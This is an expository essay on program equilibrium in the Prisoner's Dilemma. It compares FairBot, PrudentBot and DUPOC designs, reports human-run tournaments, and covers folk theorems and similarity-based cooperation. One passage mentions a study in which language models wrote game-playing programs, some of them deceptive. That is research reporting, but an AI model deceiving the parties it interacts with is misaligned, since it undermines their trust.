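With ε = 0.05, an author should submit ε-grounded FairBot even if 97 out of 100 opponents are DefectBots, because the author gains much more by cooperating with one FairBot than they can lose to one DefectBot. Two ε-grounded FairBots form an equilibrium that is payoff-dominant over two DefectBots for every ε up to 2/3, but it is risk-dominant only if ε is below 1/2.

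DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so they never do worse than DefectBot when the other program is either DefectBot or one of their own copies. They do better on average if there is any chance of meeting a copy.

Against each CooperateBot, PrudentBot scores 1 point more than the other three designs, which cooperate with CooperateBots. At θ = 1, however, it scores only 1 + 3ε against each ε-grounded FairBot instead of 3, a loss of 2 − 3ε. With ε = 0.05 the loss is 1.85, so PrudentBot with θ = 1 does better than DUPOC only if there are more than 1.85 times as many CooperateBots as ε-grounded FairBots. With θ = 1/3, PrudentBot gets the extra point without the loss.

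As an example, suppose that 10% of opponents are CooperateBots, 30% are DefectBots, 30% are ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05, and 30% are DUPOCs. These are the expected payoffs:

| Program submitted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **PrudentBot, θ = 1/3** | 2.50 |
| **DUPOC** | 2.40 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05** | 2.39 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2.10 |
| **PrudentBot, θ = 1** | 1.95 |
| **DefectBot** | 1.35 |

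The three best programs are close together. PrudentBot with the wrong threshold does worse than CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot gets nothing from the DefectBots.

### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

By these sums, PrudentBot with a low threshold is the best choice. They assume that nobody checks how a program treats CooperateBot. But the other author may be randomising between CooperateBot and Oesterheld's checker, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Against these two in equal shares, the payoffs are:

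| Program submitted | Against CooperateBot | Against the checker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **A program that cooperates only with CooperateBot** | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

PrudentBot gains one point against CooperateBot but loses two against the checker. ε-grounded FairBot does better, but it isn't the best reply. The last program passes the checker's test by cooperating with CooperateBot, but defects against the checker.

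Oesterheld's full proposal, from his interview with Filan, closes this gap with a hierarchy of programs. Above the checker is a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the checker, above that is another that checks how they treat this program, and so on. Oesterheld compares the scheme to ε-grounded FairBot, and the comparison turns out to be exact for suitable probabilities. Suppose the author submits CooperateBot with probability ε and the program $k$ levels above it with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^k$. An opponent can read the text and see which level it is facing. Defecting at level $k$ gains 1 if the author chose that level, but loses 3 if the author chose the next one, so it pays only if

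$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^k > 3\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{k+1}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \varepsilon > \frac{2}{3}$$

This is the same bound as for ε-grounded FairBot. A program that defects at every level gets $1 + 3\varepsilon$, which is what DefectBot gets against ε-grounded FairBot.

The argument works only if the other author believes in the hierarchy. Someone who meets a CooperateBot can't tell whether its author randomised or just wrote a CooperateBot. Filan thinks the second possibility is common. He points out that people do submit bad programs when the stakes are a few dollars, and that most things in the world, such as his water bottle, aren't strategic at all. For Oesterheld, the right response depends on whether anyone is likely to simulate how a program treats its opponent and act on the result. He considers this unlikely if the opponent is a water bottle, but quite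 likely if it is a program written by someone who has published on program equilibrium. He guesses that perhaps 30% of the entries in a typical tournament do nothing useful.

A program could try to check whether its opponent was strategically designed, then act as ε-grounded FairBot if it seemed so and defect otherwise. Filan worries that different authors would write this check differently and that one of them would get it wrong, so two programs meant to cooperate might defect against each other. The check would also make it harder to prove things about the program.

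In a repeated game, tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and people still consider it a sensible strategy. The problem is easier there because a player who suspects that the opponent will cooperate regardless can defect once and see what happens. A program that acts only once can't do this, so PrudentBot has to use an indirect test with DefectBot.

### Tournaments

Alex Mennen ran a one-shot tournament on the forum LessWrong in 2013. Each entrant submitted one program written in the language Scheme. In each match, a program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose an action. Each program played every other program once. Two cooperators earned 2 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one program defected, it earned 3 points and the cooperator earned 0. No program played itself, and the rules didn't allow entrants to copy each other's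 code, so a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would have defected in every match.

There were 21 entries, according to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, and the top three all ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. Much of this was luck. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28, and when a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, the order changed:

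| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else | 33 | 37.08 |
| **selbram** | Meant to copy its opponent, but never cooperated | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
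| **rpglover64** | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| **HonoreDB** | Defected against programs that cooperated with a disguised DefectBot, and copied the others | 23 | 26.43 |
| **CooperateBot** (three entries) | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |
| **SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot** | Searched the opponent's code for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

Each program would have scored 40 if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. The actual average was 29.4, so the entrants missed more than half of what they could have gained from cooperation.

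Selbram's program was meant to cooperate conditionally. It copied its opponent's action, but only after checking that the opponent could reproduce its own source code properly. Selbram had expected many more programs of this type and much more mutual cooperation. None of the other 20 programs got it to cooperate, so it worked like a DefectBot, and it did well because so many opponents cooperated with it anyway.

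Quinn's program behaved like the last program in the payoff table above, the one that exploits checkers. Quinn could realistically expect to face a checker, since the organiser had used one as the example of a valid entry. This suggests that checkers are less unusual than Oesterheld assumes, at least among people who have just read an example of one.

Only the highest score won a prize, which gave entrants a reason to lower each other's scores. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting so that programs simulating it would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. This improved Quinn's ranking but not Quinn's score. An author who cares only about their own payoff, as in the program game, would have no reason to do it.

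None of this tests the theorem about the four robust designs, since ε-grounded FairBot appeared only in 2018. A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, is more encouraging. Its 11 programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could simulate each other. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. Their authors had written them separately, but all three simulated the opponent and cooperated if it would punish a defection.

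Filan entered a later tournament on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions. Entrants wrote very short JavaScript programs, and programs that ran too long were disqualified. Each entrant could submit up to three programs, and people could bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit one serious program and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else, then bet on the serious one. One person writing all three programs can easily solve the matching problem that makes copy-checkers so fragile between strangers.

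Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had leading language models write and submit programs, both in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs were cooperative, some just maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. The models adapted their programs over repeated play, which makes their task easier than that of an author who has one attempt and can't observe the other's earlier choices.

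### Why folk theorems make the choice harder

Tennenholtz's folk theorem looks like good news because it shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium. But it shows the same for a great many other outcomes. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability $x$ and player 2 with probability $y$. Player 1 then expects $(1-x) + 3y$, and player 2 expects $(1-y) + 3x$. The theorem covers every pair for which both payoffs are at least 1, which means that

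$$x \le 3y \qquad\text{and}\qquad y \le 3x$$

Two-thirds of all possible pairs satisfy these conditions. They include one of Oesterheld's examples, in which one player always cooperates and gets 1.8, while the other cooperates 60% of the time and gets 3.4. If each author submits a copy-checker for the version of this equilibrium that favours them, the programs' texts differ, so both authors get 1.

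In other games the additional equilibria can be much worse. In the Scheduling Game, two players want to meet in the same slot, and meeting in even the least attractive one gives each player 1. Either player can hold the other to 3/7 (about 0.43) by randomising over the slots in the right proportions. The theorem therefore also covers an equilibrium in which player 1 always chooses Slot 3 and player 2 chooses it only half the time. Both players get 0.5, and neither can gain by submitting another program, because the punishment would hold them to 3/7.

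Letting programs read each other's code adds equilibria without removing the original ones in which the players choose definite actions. Duclaux and colleagues show that each of these remains an equilibrium of the program game, as a pair of programs that ignore their input and play those actions.

Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems, which game theorists often regard as positive results, because many very bad outcomes can happen too. Filan added that the more equilibria there are, the less likely the authors are to coordinate on one. Oesterheld saw one advantage in games with shared random numbers, where any mixture of two equilibrium outcomes is also an equilibrium outcome. Authors who want different outcomes can then look for a compromise, such as the shared coin toss in the Scheduling Game.

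### Revealing only how similar the programs are

If full access to source code creates too many equilibria, it may help to reveal less. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study players whose programs see only a single number, which measures how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, each author chooses a threshold $t$, and the program cooperates if the number it sees is at most $t$. The number is

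$$|t_1 - t_2| + Z$$

where $Z$ is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

If both authors choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate and each author gets 3. Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 0.9. The difference between the programs is now 0.1, so player 1's program cooperates only if $Z$ is at most 0.8, or 80% of the time. Player 2's program cooperates if $Z$ is at most 0.9, or 90% of the time. Player 1 gains 0.2 because their program defects more often but loses 0.3 because player 2's program does too. Neither author can make their program defect more often without making the two programs less similar, which makes the other program defect more often as well.

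The example has two groups of equilibria. In the first, both thresholds are 0 or lower, and both programs always defect. In the second, the thresholds are equal and can take any value above 0 and up to 1. At a common threshold $t$ in this range, each author's expected payoff is $1 + 2t$. There are still infinitely many equilibria, but each gives both authors the same payoff, and both prefer a threshold of 1, so payoff dominance selects that equilibrium.

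This kind of cooperation also tolerates small differences. If the two authors choose thresholds of 1 and 0.99, their expected payoffs are about 2.95 and 2.99, respectively. By contrast, two probabilistic DUPOCs that require cooperation with probabilities 0.90 and 0.91 both defect and get 1 each. Large differences still reduce payoffs. With thresholds of 1 and 0.5, the more cooperative author gets only 0.5 and the other gets 2.5.

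Which outcomes are equilibria depends heavily on how the difference between the programs is measured. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting too, showing that for any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other can hold them to, some measure makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure in their proof returns 0 if the two programs are exactly the prescribed pair and 1 otherwise, which again amounts to checking for copies.

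Restricting the measure of difference between programs gives a much better result. The measure must treat the two players symmetrically and be smallest for identical programs, and each player must always be able to play almost any strategy while looking as different from the opponent as possible. The game must also be symmetric, with each payoff a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players then gives them equal payoffs. If one player got less, that player could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. The result doesn't cover the Scheduling Game, because its payoffs depend on whether the two choices match.

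Even with a suitable measure of similarity, players may not find the good equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of policies, which took turns learning to respond as well as possible to each other. Policies that started out random generally ended up defecting against each other. Policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies and to exploit random opponents reached partial cooperation. Two programmers would likewise need some shared starting point and a measure they both trust.

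### Trembles and signals

Another proposal is to assume that players sometimes make mistakes. Anderlini and Sabourian (1997), in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, study common-interest games, in which one combination of payoffs is better for everyone than any other. Players repeat the game forever, using computer programs as strategies. A player has a small chance of using a different program from the one intended, which game theorists call a tremble. If these trembles cover a wide enough range of programs, only the best payoffs survive as the chance of a tremble goes to zero.

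The proof relies on a way for players to signal that they will cooperate:

1. Number all the programs that would fail to cooperate in the long run.
2. In the first round, simulate program 1 on this list and do something different. In the second round, do something different from program 2, and so on.
3. After enough rounds, the uncooperative programs that still fit this behavior are very unlikely. The other players conclude that the player intends to cooperate, and it is then in their interest to cooperate too.

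If there are more than two players, they take turns to signal. The result fails if there are infinitely many.

The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a common-interest game, because a lone defector gets more than either player gets from mutual cooperation. But choosing between versions of Cooperate with Copies is one as long as the only other option is DefectBot, since both authors get 3 if they choose the same version and 1 if they don't. Authors who faced this choice repeatedly could therefore use signals to settle on a common version. Authors who choose only once have no earlier rounds in which to signal. Anderlini also has a version of the result for one-shot games in which two players communicate beforehand, but authors who can communicate can simply agree on a text.

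### Selection in populations

One can also ask which programs would spread if successful ones became more common. Critch and colleagues leave open the question of when a population containing DUPOCs would evolve until every program is G-fair, meaning that it provably cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. DUPOCs push the population toward this outcome because they cooperate with every G-fair program and never let a defector exploit them.

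CooperateBots could get in the way. In a population of DUPOCs, a CooperateBot earns 3 like everyone else, so nothing stops CooperateBots from becoming more common by chance. If their share is $c$ and the rest are DUPOCs, a newly arrived DefectBot earns

$$4c + (1-c) = 1 + 3c$$

The average payoff to DefectBots is more than 3 once CooperateBots make up over two-thirds of the population. DefectBots can then spread at the CooperateBots' expense, even though they gain nothing from the DUPOCs.

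Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could prevent this by driving out the CooperateBots, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. This is the best argument for exploiting CooperateBots that doesn't depend on guessing an individual author's intentions. But CooperateBot is G-fair and PrudentBot isn't, so replacing CooperateBots with PrudentBots could make a population safer from DefectBots while moving it away from the kind of population Critch and colleagues ask about.

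They also point out that PrudentBot's additional proof search has a cost. Suppose this cost is $\kappa$ per match. Compared with DUPOC, PrudentBot gains 1 whenever it meets a CooperateBot, so it does better only if

$$c > \kappa$$

Once CooperateBots are rarer than that, DUPOCs do better than PrudentBots and start to replace them. CooperateBots use no compute on proof search, so they have a small advantage among DUPOCs and become more common again. The population may keep cycling instead of settling on one program.
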